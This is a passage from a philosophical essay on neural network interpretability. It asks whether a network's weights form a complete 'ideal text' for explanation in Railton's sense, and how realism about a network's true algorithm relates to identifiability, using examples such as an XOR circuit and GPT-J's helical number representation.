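Despite their realism, they accept that the best explanation depends on which concepts people already have and what they want to do. Someone who wants to make crude interventions may need less detail than someone who has to guarantee a system's safety. They quote a saying that nobody can interpret a network as such, only "at a given scale of precision", and add that people must also choose how to measure precision. These choices correspond closely to ℰ and D.

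*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that it doesn't need to reject realism, because a realist who wants to find the true algorithm also needs evidence that singles it out. Whether the evidence can do so is the question of identifiability. The reply is correct about what a realist is entitled to claim, but it leaves open whether there could be a true algorithm that no evidence singles out. Realism and the paper's view give different verdicts only on accounts that answer every possible query the same way. A realist has to say either that one of those accounts is true for a reason no test could reveal, or that they are the same explanation in different words.

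### Whether the weights are an ideal text

A realist might reply that the full explanation of a network is already available, since researchers have all its weights and can record every step of a computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such a record the "straightforward explanation" and point out that it is a formal proof that the network gives a certain output for a certain input. The record takes only a few lines for the equality network on (1,1,1,0), but for a language model it would contain billions of multiplications, and they don't consider it a good explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

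A network's weights, together with the rule for each unit, determine the result of every input and every intervention. They therefore determine the true answer to every causal query about the network, including those that nobody has asked. In this respect they resemble the ideal text of Railton's *Probability, explanation, and information* (1981), which contains everything that bears on an event, whether or not anyone could read it. A record of one run is not enough, since it doesn't show what would have happened with a different input or intervention.

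This weakens Lloyd and Anderson's objection that the ideal text makes no practical difference because nobody can look anything up in it. Researchers can look things up in the ideal text for a network. If one account of the XOR circuit implies an output of 1 after a swap and another implies 0, they can run the circuit to check. They don't need to rely on an accepted theory, as they would to find out whether the planets influenced Kennedy's death.

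The network's weights don't show how it came to have them. A full answer to why GPT-J represents numbers on a helix would have to include its training data and how training changed the network. Railton's text would contain this history. Researchers could in principle record it, because training is also a computation, but they can't recover it from the finished model.

The higher levels of the text pose a harder problem, because Railton wanted it to describe mechanisms at every level and the weights don't specify which algorithms belong at the higher ones. If the text includes every algorithm that some alignment map matches to the network, it includes nearly all those that give the right outputs, so an algorithm's inclusion tells us very little about it. If the text includes only some of them, we need a reason to exclude the others beyond just their being inconsistent with the weights. Salmon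 hoped the text would determine what is relevant, but at these levels someone would have to decide that before writing it.

People also need something much shorter than the full record. Studies of human understanding suggest we can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts, so any account a person can use will leave out almost everything. Each omission may lead to wrong answers to some queries. We can determine from the weights how many answers are wrong and which ones, but not whether those errors are acceptable.

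The engineer is given rules of thumb for how GPT-J adds, while the mathematician is given the helix. This approach gives a more definite answer to whether the engineer has been misinformed. If the two accounts, each with its map, predict different results for the same intervention, the weights determine which prediction is wrong, even if the account that made it suits her purposes better. If the accounts agree about every intervention, she and the mathematician have learned the same facts in different forms.
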